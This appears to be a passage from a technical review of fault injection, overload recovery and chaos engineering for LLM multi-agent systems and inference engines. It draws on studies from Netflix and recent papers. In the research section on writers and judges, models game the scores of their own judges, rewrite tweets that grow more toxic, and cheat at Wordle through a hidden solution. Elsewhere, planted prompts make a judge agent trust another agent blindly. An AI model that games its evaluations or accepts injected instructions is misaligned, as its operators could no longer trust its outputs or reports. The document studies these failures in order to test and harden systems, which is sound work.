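Under faults, the full version did much better than the two partial versions put together. Checking can't revive an agent that has stopped, and replacement does little about unnoticed bad output. In a separate cost comparison, the protection accounted for about a third of the spending on model calls.

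The scrambled words were probably easier to catch than the errors a working refund service would produce. On two software benchmarks, the supervising programs identified 75% to 82% of the agents whose outputs were scrambled. When the researchers instead planted deliberately misleading content, the figure fell to between 56% and 60%. They also assumed that the supervising programs and the component that replaces agents would never fail. That assumption is risky, because automatic failover made the AWS outage worse.

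Lee and colleagues' experiments are unusual in combining faults, and the results suggest that testing faults one at a time can underestimate the harm they do together. EvoMAC, another system they tested, completed 73% of one set of software tasks without faults. It completed between 48% and 64% with any one of the three faults, but only 24% with all three. The 24% figure is a rough estimate because results varied a lot between trials.

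### Faults in instructions, plans and routing

Zhou and colleagues changed only the messages between agents. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, covered more of the system with 15 fault types and three ways of injecting them. The examples in the table apply their methods to the refund service.

| What the tester changes | Fault types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Unclear role, blind trust in another agent, conflicting instructions, vague instructions | An added line tells the checking agent to accept every decision |
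| Agents' outputs and memory | Impossible plan, missing key information, lost memory, over-compressed history, invented fact, wrong tool, wrong value, wrong format | The interceptor changes the order date in the summary |
| Message routing | Message returned to its sender, message repeated many times, message sent to the wrong agents | The decision agent receives the same summary five times |

Simple code can cut a message short or repeat it, but another language model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the plausible false facts. The tests covered three existing systems, each run with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. The robustness score considers only the tasks a system solved without the fault and is the share of those it still solved with the fault.

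Table-Critic is a closed-loop system in which one agent answers a question about a table, a judge looks for errors, and a third agent corrects them before the answer goes out. Given impossible plans, it scored above 89% with both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT, which passes work one way through a series of agents, scored 56% with GPT-5 and 44% with DeepSeek-V3. Jia and colleagues concluded that closed loops neutralised over 40% of the faults that cause linear workflows to collapse.

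But Table-Critic was answering questions about tables while MetaGPT was writing code, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gap came from the loop. Lee and colleagues' comparison is better evidence that checking helps, because they kept the tasks the same when they removed the peer checks. Even with its loop, Table-Critic scored only 17% to 41% when the user's instructions were contradictory or vague, probably because its judge was working from the same flawed request.

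The stronger model, GPT-5, was often more robust. When the researchers planted invented facts in MetaGPT, it scored 45% with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. The order reversed when they told Table-Critic's judge to trust the answering agent without checking, then planted errors in that agent's reasoning. Table-Critic scored 6.3% with GPT-5 and 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3, because GPT-5 followed the instruction while DeepSeek-V3 often checked anyway.

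This result is narrower than "stronger models are less robust". Operators usually want an agent to follow its instructions, and one that ignores a bad instruction may ignore a good one too. A better lesson is to keep at least one check outside the prompts. In the refund service, ordinary code could compare the order date with the 30-day limit, and no change to an agent's instructions would switch that check off.

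Jia and colleagues sorted the ways the systems coped with faults into four tiers:

- Mechanism: the system's structure helps, for example through a correction loop or an automatic retry.
- Rule: fixed code handles the problem, for example by deleting duplicate messages.
- Prompt: an agent's instructions keep it in its role.
- Reasoning: the model itself notices that something is wrong.

The first two tiers worked best on faults with an obvious form. MetaGPT's fixed rules caught every repeated, returned or misdirected message, and the system completed over 93% of those tasks. After tool-use errors, the systems' mechanisms always repaired the immediate problem when they responded, but the task success rate was sometimes just over 61%. A test that stops once the system has repaired the fault can therefore miss later damage.

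The figures for the other two tiers are less useful. Jia and colleagues report that both tiers responded in 100% of the relevant runs, but MetaGPT still failed every task in the blind-trust test, so the response rate evidently includes responses that didn't help. GPT-5 also labelled most of the behaviour, although it was one of the models under test. On a sample, its labels agreed closely with human labels (kappa 0.94).

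### Chains that reduce errors

Most of these experiments suggest that errors travel easily down a chain of agents, but *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that chains tend to reduce them. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored their lack of factual support from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

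In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, a reduction of about 36%. From one agent to the next, the chain corrected 35% of the tracked claims, reduced the error in another 19%, left 21% unchanged and made 7% worse. Most of the rest disappeared from the answer. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because agents sometimes removed correct claims or made them wrong.

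Part of the improvement probably came from the choice of models. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 over the whole main experiment, exactly the average for the first agents, and LLaMA-3-70B averaged 0.272, exactly the average for the third agents. Evidently GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA always went third, so the main experiment can't separate the effect of the chain from the effect of ending with a different model.

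A further test put the models in six different orders. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, about a fifth lower than its average of 0.418 when it went first. Chains therefore seem to reduce errors, but by less than the main result suggests.

Zhou and colleagues' results conflict with those of the other studies mostly because the agents had different information available. Photosynthesis appears many times in a language model's training data, so one agent can correct another's mistake about it. In Zhou and colleagues' tasks, the evidence often existed only in the message that the fault damaged. Similarly, a chain of refund agents might correct a false statement about consumer law, but their training data would not include the date a particular customer ordered a coat.

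The type of error also differs. Jamshidi and colleagues mainly followed mistakes the agents made themselves. Their design also included chains with planted errors, but they don't give separate results for those. Planted errors can behave quite differently from one another, as Xie and colleagues found with bare claims and false notices.

An average can improve while the task still fails. Suppose a refund summary contains ten false claims and later agents correct nine of them. The error count has fallen by 90%, but if the remaining error is the order date, the shop still pays the wrong refund.

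### Realistic faults and reliable grading

Testers invented most of the faults in these experiments, and real faults may occur in very different proportions. The 80.2% failure rate, for example, applies to tasks that encountered one of the chosen faults, not to deployments in general. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) addresses part of this problem by basing its mix of faults on incidents from 1,774 software repositories that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools. The tests also varied how long a fault lasted, since a retry can get past a brief fault but not a permanent one. A larger model was not more fault-tolerant. An operator could base its own mix of faults on its records, for example by counting how often each warehouse sends an ambiguous date.

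Where the fault enters also affects what a test can find. AgentChaos (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) alters the replies from a model's API, according to Zhou and colleagues, whose own interceptor does not. All four refund agents use one model service, so a single interceptor there could test the effect of a bad reply to any one of them, or to all four at once.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) provides a good model for grading. Its test agents booked meetings and flights, handled support tickets and processed orders. Code then checked the final state of the records, such as whether the right passenger had a confirmed booking, so no language model had to judge the result. A test of the refund service could similarly compare its payments with a list of the refunds it should have issued.

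Gupta also reworded the tasks without changing their meaning, which cut one model's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. Among the tool faults, rate limits, which make a service refuse requests that come too fast, did the most harm, but the differences were small. Agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs under rate limits, 77 under a mixture of faults and 79 under timeouts. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while one that reflected on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. These agents worked alone, so the results show how a fault might start a cascade but not how it would spread.

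If a language model does the grading, it shouldn't know which run contains the fault. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tests whether diagnostic tools can find injected faults. It first removes all the injection labels from the records and keeps the answers separately. By contrast, the scoring model in Yu and colleagues' work on REPA received a description of the fault.

Many of the models in these tests are now old. Gupta used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Lee and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4.1 mini. When they gave the agents newer reasoning models, success with scrambled prompts rose from 65% to between 74% and 79%. The exact failure rates will therefore date quickly, but a second way to get the evidence should remain useful because its benefit doesn't depend on how capable the receiving agent is.

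The workflows were also small. Zhou and colleagues' largest layout had four agents working on one task. A lost message in such a test can ruin that task but can't create a backlog that delays thousands of other customers.

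## Experiments on overload and feedback loops

Two experiments from November 2026 tested whether inference engines recover after a temporary overload. An inference engine runs a language model on graphics processors (GPUs) and shares the GPUs among incoming calls. The refund service's model service would rely on one. Other researchers have let agents repeat a task many times or put groups of agents in a shared environment.

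### Retries after a surge

In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested the open-source engine vLLM with a small Qwen model on one GPU. This setup could handle about 2.8 calls a second. They sent calls at 0.6 times capacity, raised the rate to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, then returned it to 0.6 for 720 seconds. If an attempt took longer than 120 seconds, the client disconnected and sent the call again, up to three times.

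During the surge, the engine fell behind by 1.7 × 107 ≈ 182 seconds' worth of work. Afterwards it had 0.4 of its capacity to spare, enough to clear the backlog in 182 / 0.4 = 455 seconds. With retries off, service recovered after 480 to 540 seconds. With retries on, none of the calls that arrived during the 720 seconds got an answer within the 14 minutes allowed. Each call had turned into four attempts, a load of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 times capacity. The engine was still completing work at over 95% of capacity, but the clients it was completing that work for had disconnected.

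Cancellation, in which the engine drops a request when its client disconnects, did not restore service in any of the runs with retries on. It raised the share of calls answered to only 13–15% on this model and 28–38% on two others.

The likely reason is that cancelled requests still used up the engine's capacity. An engine has to process a whole prompt before it can generate any output, and it can't withdraw work already on the GPU. Between 79% and 85% of the prompt tokens it processed belonged to requests it later cancelled. Each cancelled attempt could also lead to a retry, which joined the back of a queue about 120 seconds long. By the time the engine reached a retry, there was typically less than half a second left before the client disconnected again. AWS's lease manager got stuck in a similar way in October 2025, when its work timed out before it could finish.

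vLLM's own count of prompt tokens gave a misleading picture of all this. It adds a prompt only when the first token of the answer appears, so it missed a third to a half of the prompt work. An operator who relied on it could have concluded that the engine had capacity to spare.

### Controls and their costs

Zhang and Wang also tested ways to limit the retries. A retry budget rejects retries once they exceed 10% of first attempts. Coalescing connects a retry to the request already running for the same call, so the engine does the work only once. In the table, "later calls" are those that arrived at least two minutes after the surge. The rows come from separate groups of runs, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

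| Control | Service recovered | Surge calls answered | Later calls answered within 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 51–53% | 0% |
| Retry budget | Yes | 51–54% | 78–82% |
| Retry budget and cancellation | Yes | 51–53% | 99% |
| Coalescing | Yes | 100% | 83–90% |
| Coalescing and cancellation after 10 seconds | Yes | 100% | 89% |

The retry budget protected later calls but didn't help the surge calls, nearly half of which never got an answer. With coalescing, every call got an answer, though nearly half of the surge calls got theirs late.

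Combining coalescing with immediate cancellation brought the failure back, because cancellation removed the running request that the retry would have joined. A team that tested the two controls separately could easily make this mistake, since cancellation speeds up recovery when clients don't retry. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling solved the problem, because the client always retried within three seconds. But the system never had to cancel anything in those runs, so they don't show how well the delay works when clients leave for good.

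Limiting vLLM's queue to 100 requests also restored service, but only 41% of surge calls got an answer, fewer than with no control. A limit of 338 requests, which take about 120 seconds to clear, restored service in some runs but not others. This fits the simulation by Isaacs and colleagues, in which a server recovered with a queue that cleared within the deadline but not with a longer one.

A refund decision is still useful if it arrives late, so coalescing would suit the refund service. The version of OpenAI's Python library that the researchers tested doesn't give a call and its retries a shared identifier, so the service's developers would have to label each call themselves, for example with the case number and the step.

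A smaller surge would not have revealed the problem. At 1.5 times capacity, the backlog was about 54 seconds and all three models recovered despite retries. At twice capacity, it was about 107 seconds, close to the 120-second deadline, and one of the three models did not recover. Each of these settings was run only once, and every experiment used the same version of vLLM, one type of GPU and artificial prompts. The percentages may not apply to other systems, but any team can compare its likely backlog with its clients' deadline. If clients wait ten minutes, it would take a backlog of about ten minutes to start the same loop.

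### When sessions outgrow the cache

Turning off retries doesn't remove every loop. An agent normally resends its whole conversation with each call. The engine therefore keeps a cache of its earlier processing, so that it only has to process the new text. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, replayed 216 recorded coding sessions in which 98% of the prompt tokens had already appeared in the previous call. They found that this saving can disappear after a surge:

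1. The surge adds sessions, and their combined conversations outgrow the cache. The engine discards the ones it used least recently.
2. When a session whose conversation is gone makes its next call, the engine has to process the whole conversation again.
3. The extra work slows calls, so sessions stay open longer.
4. New sessions keep arriving, and even more conversations compete for the cache.

The researchers used another open-source engine, SGLang, on two GPUs, one to process prompts and one to write answers. Sessions arrived at 3.3 a minute, which used only a twelfth of the engine's capacity for processing prompts. When arrivals rose by a third for ten minutes, the engine recovered within twenty minutes. When arrivals doubled for ten minutes, it did not recover in the remaining hour of the test. The share of prompt tokens found in the cache fell from 95% to 27%, and the median wait for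 the first token rose from 0.2 seconds to about a minute.

Of the sessions that arrived in that hour, 17 finished acceptably fast (roughly, within four times the ideal duration), compared with 138 in a run without a surge. The engine still completed 80% as many calls as in that run, so an operator who counted only completed calls would have missed most of the damage.

Lu and colleagues then tested the explanation by removing the suspected cause. They compared two runs that had the same ordinary arrivals plus a ten-minute burst of short sessions. In one run they ended all the burst sessions when the burst stopped, and service recovered within two minutes. In the other they let those sessions finish, which took up to 25 minutes. By then the ordinary sessions were accumulating, and by minute 90 there were 2.4 times as many as in a run with no burst.

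### Conditions for collapse

In these runs, the cache stopped helping when the active conversations reached about twice its size. An engine is vulnerable if it gets to that point before it runs out of memory for writing answers. The approximate condition is

C < D / (2f),

where C is the size of the cache, D is the memory for writing answers, and f is the fraction of active sessions that the engine is serving at any moment. The rest are waiting for tools. The two-GPU system had C = 1.09 million tokens and D = 1.66 million, so it was vulnerable if f was below 1.66 / (2 × 1.09) ≈ 0.76. Slow tools lower f, because a waiting session still needs its place in the cache but isn't writing anything. A slow order database could therefore make the refund service's engine more likely to collapse.

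A version of this model that also includes processing speeds flagged all 17 simulated deployments in which the cache failed first. It wrongly flagged 8 of the other 19, so it is better for choosing what to test than for predicting failures.

Whether a collapsed engine recovers depends on how much new work arrives. In simulations of a four-GPU system, a collapsed engine finished sessions at 20–31% of the arrival rate that would normally overload it. The researchers ran the system at 50% of that overload rate, then quadrupled arrivals for ten minutes. Afterwards, it recovered in every run if arrivals fell to 10% of the overload rate, but in none if they fell only to 20%. An operator whose system normally runs at 50% might therefore have to turn away four sessions in five. Engineers in Huang and colleagues' survey often lacked a starting figure for how far to cut the load. Measuring how fast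 a collapsed test system finishes work would provide one.

Lu and colleagues propose BASIN, a scheduler that predicts how long each conversation will become and limits how many can be active at once. It also stores conversations in idle memory and turns away sessions if demand stays too high. On four GPUs, a simplified version without the predictions finished 1.2 to 1.7 times as many sessions at an acceptable speed as Continuum, an existing scheduler for agents. On a two-GPU system where generating answers was the bottleneck, it had almost no advantage, with 56.7 sessions an hour against Continuum's 55.3.

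The full version ran only in simulation, where it beat the best alternative by a factor of 1.2 to 2.05. It turned away up to 2.2% of sessions in one series of surges. In a test with long answers and heavy traffic, a tenth of new sessions waited at least 20 to 34 minutes to start. The simulator's predictions were within 12% of the results of six real runs that the researchers had not used to tune it, but for one combination of rival methods it predicted 2.6 times the measured result.

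All the hardware tests used one model on one engine. The loop could arise in any engine that relies on a limited cache for long conversations, but the twofold threshold is less general. In simulations with two prompt-processing machines, the threshold ranged from 0.55 to 1.38 times its usual value, depending on how the system divided calls between them.

### A writer and its judge

Repetition can cause problems even when a system has plenty of capacity. Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. The term usually refers to training, but a deployed model can also do this by responding to feedback in its conversation, which researchers call in-context reward hacking.

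*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) had one language model both edit and judge 23 college application essays over five rounds. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose while scores from human graders stalled and then fell. The same model stayed close to the human scores when it judged each essay without seeing the earlier rounds. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant when the model saw different amounts of the history as editor and as judge, and it was smaller with GPT-4.

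Pan and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by a different group, led by Alexander Pan, in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to attract more engagement from simulated people. The tweets also became more toxic, a trend that a test of one tweet would not have shown.

Later work suggests that newer models can learn to cheat during a task. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of the earlier games and a hidden way to find the solution. Three of the models cheated, and the other two never did in this setup. The cheating often began only after several games, so a test of a single game would have missed much of it. Once a model had cheated, it almost always did so again.

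The refund service would have a similar loop if its checking agent scored each decision and sent it back for improvement. A tester could run several rounds, then have a judge that hasn't seen the earlier decisions grade the final one.

### Agents that all make the same choice

Agents can also overload a resource just by reasoning alike. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated two servers, A and B, in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Server A had just recovered from a failure, but its status report still listed it as down. Nine agents each had one job and one last chance to submit it. They all saw a record of a successful request to A, but could not see one another's choices.

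A could take six jobs and B could take two. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

An agent alone would always succeed at A, but if all nine choose A, three fail while B goes unused. With four of the five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, almost all the agents chose A, and they completed about six jobs on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9. A coordinated group could complete eight, and agents that each chose A independently with 74% probability would average 7.4.

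Giving each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it, raised the average to 7.25 for both Sol and Gemini. When all nine agents in a group got the same number, the averages were only 5.1 and 5.5. The overall share of agents choosing A was almost the same either way, so a tester who questioned the agents one at a time would have seen almost no difference. The random numbers had little or no effect on the other two models in that comparison.

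The loss also disappeared in the two models tested with six jobs instead of nine, or with a second chance to submit. A test with few jobs could therefore pass even though a busier system would waste capacity.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports that groups of seven adaptive agents overloaded a scarce resource more often than simple agents that flipped a weighted coin. The adaptive agents did better when the resource could serve more than about half the group. This is weak evidence about current agents, because the models were tiny and old, such as GPT-2. Johnson also set the coin's odds to match the resource's capacity, which the adaptive agents didn't know.

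### Orders along a supply chain

In the Beer Game, a classic management exercise, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order stock from the next in line. Delays can turn small changes in customer demand into large swings further up the chain. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave the four roles to AI agents and ran the same 25-week game 30 times with identical customer demand.

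The researchers measured how much each agent's order for a given week varied between runs. The retailer, which dealt directly with customers, ordered nearly the same amounts in every run. Orders varied more further up the chain and in later weeks. The researchers did not test an agent alone, but the retailer comes closest, and its orders gave little sign of the instability seen elsewhere.

With the model Qwen-3 4B, average costs were 77% lower than those of student teams, but the worst run cost 2,847 against an average of 1,585. Taking the most common of 10 or 100 answers for each order did not reduce the variation between runs. A fixed spending limit cut average costs by 25% to 41% for three other models. Training the agents on the costs of the whole chain improved reliability most.

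This kind of amplification can occur without language models. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) ran a similar chain with a textbook ordering rule, and the variance of the supplier's orders was about 41 times that of customer demand. With three small language models, the ratio ranged from 13 to 130 in ordinary conditions.

Amar's most useful results for testers concern measurement. When a call to a model failed, the software recorded an order of zero, so a technical fault looked like an agent's decision. Chance also had a large effect. Two runs with the same model, settings and customer demand, and no failed calls, produced supplier figures of 8 and 134. In such a system, the difference between two matched runs could easily be larger than the effect of an injected fault, so a single pair would be almost useless.

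### A simulated marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a market in which up to 100 buying agents dealt with 300 agents representing businesses. The buyers searched for a business, exchanged messages, received offers and paid. The researchers added up the value of each suitable purchase minus the price paid, then compared the total with those calculated for hypothetical outcomes, such as every customer getting the cheapest suitable offer.

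The best models came close to that ideal when the market showed them only the three best matches. With an ordinary search, going from three results to 100 reduced the total by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Buyers also took the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time.

The study didn't compare its results with those of a buyer acting alone, so it can't separate the effect of the market from each agent's own tendencies. A tester could detect the preference for first offers by giving one buyer the same three offers in different orders. In a market, this preference could let businesses gain more by replying quickly than by improving their offers. But the simulated businesses couldn't learn from earlier sales, so the study didn't test whether they would start to compete on speed.

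## Chaos engineering on running systems

The experiments described so far mostly ran on systems researchers had set up for testing. Chaos engineering often tests the system customers are using, because a copy can differ from the original in ways that hide faults. OpenAI's staging cluster, for example, was too small to reveal the fault that took down ChatGPT in December 2024.

### From fire drills to Chaos Monkey

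In 2003, Jesse Robbins was working to make Amazon's website more reliable. Robbins drew on training as a firefighter to start GameDay, a series of exercises in which Amazon deliberately caused major failures. Google began similar exercises in 2006.

Netflix automated the idea in 2011, while moving its service to Amazon's cloud. Its program Chaos Monkey picked servers at random during working hours and shut them down. Netflix wanted such failures to be so routine that engineers would design for them. It later added Chaos Kong, a roughly monthly exercise that simulates the loss of a whole Amazon region. Netflix can't switch off a region, so it redirects customers' requests as if the region had failed.

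### The method

Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), all at Netflix, set out the method in *Chaos Engineering*, an article first published in 2016. It starts from the steady state, the measurable normal behaviour of the whole system. Netflix used the number of customers who start a video each second, which follows a regular daily pattern. An experiment then has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of the steady state.
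2. Predict that it will stay the same in a control group and an experimental group.
3. Introduce a realistic fault, such as a crashed server or a severed connection, in the experimental group only.
4. Look for a difference between the groups that would disprove the prediction.

The article recommends running experiments on the live production system. It also recommends automating them, because Netflix engineers changed the system hundreds of times a day and old results soon went out of date. It mentions restricting a fault to some users and ending an experiment early, but doesn't list these as principles. *Observability and Chaos Engineering on System Calls for Containerized Applications in Docker* (2019) lists a fifth principle, controlling the blast radius, which is how much of the system or how many users an experiment can affect.

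The measure of steady state determines what an experiment can find. For an online shop, Basiri and colleagues suggest completed purchases per second. The equivalent for the refund service would be completed refunds per hour, which would include the mistaken coat refund. A fault that made every old order look recent could raise that number. The service would therefore also need a measure of correctness, such as the share of its decisions that match what a simple program calculates from the original order record.

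### Netflix's automated platform

Netflix later built the Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP) to run these experiments on live traffic. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) explains ChAP with an example test of the bookmarks service, which stores where a customer stopped watching. If bookmarks fail, customers should still be able to start a video from the beginning.

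In this example, the service that calls bookmarks runs on 180 servers. ChAP starts two copies of it, each on two servers. The program that receives every request to Netflix randomly assigns 1% of users to a control group and another 1% to a treatment group. It labels their requests so that each group's requests go to its own copy. The treatment group's labels also make every call to bookmarks return an error. Both groups use small, newly started copies, so any quirks of such copies should affect both groups equally.

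ChAP receives counts of successful and failed video starts for both groups every second, and it stops the experiment if the treatment group does too badly. Netflix's usual monitoring data were about five minutes old, which was too old for this purpose. When the experiment ends, a statistical program compares the groups.

Other rules limit the harm. Experiments run only on weekdays from 9 am to 5 pm, when engineers are at work. Together, concurrent experiments can affect no more than 5% of the traffic in any region, and none can run while Netflix is moving traffic out of a troubled region.

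A companion program chooses many of the experiments. For each connection between services, it can make calls fail or delay them to just under or just over the timeout. It ranks the experiments partly by how much traffic uses the connection, and skips any it classifies as unsafe.

These experiments revealed several badly set timeouts, as well as services that were more important to the business than their owners had intended. In one test, a delay of about 900 milliseconds tied up every thread in a program's pool for one kind of call. A pool has ten threads by default, so with that delay it could make only about 11 calls a second. The program then stopped making these calls for a while and returned a standard fallback answer to every request. The timeout was too long for the pool size, as in Google's example of hung requests, and the remedy was to shorten it. Netflix found some other mismatched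 timeouts without an experiment, by displaying the settings together.

The paper describes an incident at Netflix that the platform could not simulate. One experiment showed that Netflix could cope when a certain service returned errors, but in the incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find them. The AWS outage of October 2025 began with a similar fault, an empty list of addresses.

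Problems on rare devices were also hard to see. If a fault stops every customer with an unusual brand of television from watching, the total number of video starts barely changes. Error counts are more sensitive, but one device that fails repeatedly can distort them. The counts were so noisy that Netflix had to raise the error threshold for the automatic stop substantially.

### What a small group can't show

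Netflix has millions of customers, so even 1% is a large sample. Suppose the refund service handles 10,000 cases a day and gets 2% of them wrong, and a fault raises that to 5%. With 1% of cases in each group, a day's results would be about two wrong decisions in the control group and five in the treatment group, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference would reach three standard errors after about 670 cases in each group, or a week. By then, the experiment would have caused about 20 extra wrong decisions.

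A small blast radius can also hide the overload a tester is looking for. If a fault affects only 1% of calls and turns each of those into four attempts, total load rises by just 3%.

An example in *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments*, an earlier account of ChAP by Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues (2017), has this problem. Service A normally calls service B, which uses service C. When C becomes overloaded, B fails too, and A falls back to calling C directly, which adds to C's load. The researchers hoped that ChAP would find such failures, but their sample experiment sent only 0.15% of traffic to the group with the fault. So few extra calls wouldn't overload C, although a record of them would show where the fallback went. A tester needs a much larger exercise or a full-sized copy of the system to see the overload itself.

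### Working back from a correct result

Testers also have to choose which faults to inject. If a request depends on 100 services and each can work or fail, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. Testing only combinations of exactly four failures still leaves 3.9 million. Choosing at random wastes many trials on combinations that can't cause a failure, and asking experts to choose takes a lot of their time.

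Lineage-driven fault injection starts from a correct result and traces its lineage, meaning everything the result depended on. It then searches for the smallest sets of faults that would block every known way of getting that result. If injecting one of these sets makes the system fail, the tester has found a bug. If the system succeeds by another route, the method adds that route to its model and searches for faults that would block it as well.

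Suppose the refund service can get an order date from its database or a backup copy, and can run its agents on a main model service or a backup. According to these backups,

correct refund = (database or backup copy) and (main model or backup model).

The method doesn't know about the backups at the start, but discovers them as it goes.

| Trial | Components disabled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Database | Correct refund, using the backup copy |
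| 2 | Main model | Correct refund, using the backup model |
| 3 | Database and backup copy | No correct refund |
| 4 | Main model and backup model | No correct refund |

Disabling every combination of the four components would take 15 trials. Of the 11 that the method skips, six leave a known source of both the date and the model, and five include a pair that trial 3 or 4 already covers. The number of trials skipped grows quickly as components are added.

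Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) adapted the method to Netflix in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*. The original prototype could test only programs written in a special research language, so the researchers used records of which services took part in each request. A single record doesn't show what the backups are, so the program identified them through its own experiments.

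The researchers also had to decide what counted as a correct result. Some requests returned a success code even though the customer saw an error, so the researchers used reports from customers' devices. Some faults stopped those reports too, so they counted a missing report as a failure. A tester of the refund service should also count missing data as a failure, since a fault that disables the dashboard would otherwise look like a period without errors.

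They mainly tested the request that loads the Netflix app's opening screen. In one trial, they disabled a cache that held a ready-made list of films. Netflix rebuilt the list using other services, so from then on the program disabled the cache only together with one of those services. After just under 200 experiments, it had covered its model of the request and found 11 new critical failures that could stop customers from watching. Several required a combination of faults.

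Comparing 200 with 2¹⁰⁰ probably overstates the reduction, because nobody would try every combination. Trying each of 100 services alone takes only 100 experiments and might have found some of the 11 bugs. The researchers didn't run random injection on the same request. The earlier laboratory work is better evidence for the method, because Alvaro and colleagues report that it found bugs there with orders of magnitude fewer runs than random injection.

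The method also looks only for missing supports, so it would skip a trial in which a working backup remains, even if that backup would fail under the full load. The Netflix version also did not explore different orderings of events, which Alvaro and Andrus listed as future work in the slides *monkeys in lab coats ii*. The race between AWS's two updaters depended on the order of events.

### When an agent copes only some of the time

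In *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, Alvaro and Tymon acknowledge another weakness of the method: it assumes that a system that has survived a fault once will survive it every time. That is doubtful for any large system, because timing varies, and even more doubtful for language-model agents, which can respond differently to the same input.

Suppose the order database fails and the records-search agent finds the date in the customer's confirmation email 80% of the time. A single trial will probably succeed. The method then records the email as a backup and never disables the database alone again, although that fault causes a failure in one case in five. A tester would need 14 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04. At that rate, 200 experiments become 2,800, which is manageable in a test environment but much harder to justify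 running on live customers.

Netflix's rule for avoiding false alarms would make this worse, because it counted an experiment as finding a bug only if more than 75% of the affected requests failed. A fault that made 20% of them fail would not count. Alvaro and Tymon suggest replacing fixed backups with probabilities. For the refund service, the model would then record that the email works 80% of the time, and a tester could decide whether that was good enough.

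An agent's decision is also harder to trace. A record of calls shows that the decision agent received a summary, but not which sentence it relied on or whether it ignored the summary altogether. Matched runs with and without a given sentence would help to show whether that sentence affected the decision.

Alvaro and Tymon also conjecture that injecting only delays, and only between components, could address most bugs in fault-handling code. They reason that simpler tests can cover error messages and corrupted replies. This approach would suit the refund service badly because it would miss the faults that agents are most likely to accept without reporting a problem. In the message experiments by Zhou and colleagues, no failures from lost or late evidence were silent, but most failures from partly missing evidence were.

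*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) judges that the principle of choosing faults by working backwards from outcomes also applies to coding agents. It rates the evidence for this as only "directional" because it comes from ordinary data-management software.

### Chaos engineering for language-model agents

*Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) is a PhD plan to adapt the whole practice of chaos engineering to teams of agents. Owotogbe would first collect known failure modes from publications and open-source tools, then build a framework for injecting faults such as agent crashes and communication delays, and finally try it with the consulting firm Deloitte as a way to audit and certify agent systems. The tests would run in sandboxes, isolated from real customers.

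The plan reports no experiments on agents, and Owotogbe expects to finish in December 2028. The first completed part is *Chaos Engineering* (2024), a literature review of ordinary chaos engineering. It advises organisations with little experience to run experiments by hand before automating them, which seems sensible for agents too.

Other work is more advanced, but little of the evidence comes from production. *ReliabilityBench* was, to Gupta's knowledge, the first systematic use of chaos engineering principles to evaluate language-model agents, but its faults and tasks were simulated. The fault injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, from October 2026, is meant for staging systems before deployment. Unlike ChAP, neither compares a treatment group of real customers with a control group. Companies may be running such experiments on their agents without publishing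 the results.

Language models can also do the testing. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) presents ChaosEater, which uses a team of agents to plan an experiment, run it and repair the weaknesses it finds. On a small web server with a planted weakness, it made the right repair in all five runs, each of which took about 11 minutes and cost about $0.21. On a larger demonstration online shop, it succeeded in four of five runs, each of which took about 25 minutes and cost about $0.84.

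These results partly address the complaint that chaos engineering needs rare experts. But the researchers had planted simple weaknesses, such as a server set never to restart, and they restrict ChaosEater to development environments for security reasons. Using it on the refund service would also add another group of agents that could make mistakes.

### Whether the practice reduces outages

The Netflix papers show that chaos engineering finds real faults that ordinary testing missed. They don't compare outage rates before and after adoption, or between teams that used it and teams that didn't. Basiri and colleagues say that Chaos Monkey led all Netflix engineers to routinely design for the loss of a server. This is plausible, but it is the company's own account, and Netflix was improving its systems in other ways at the same time.

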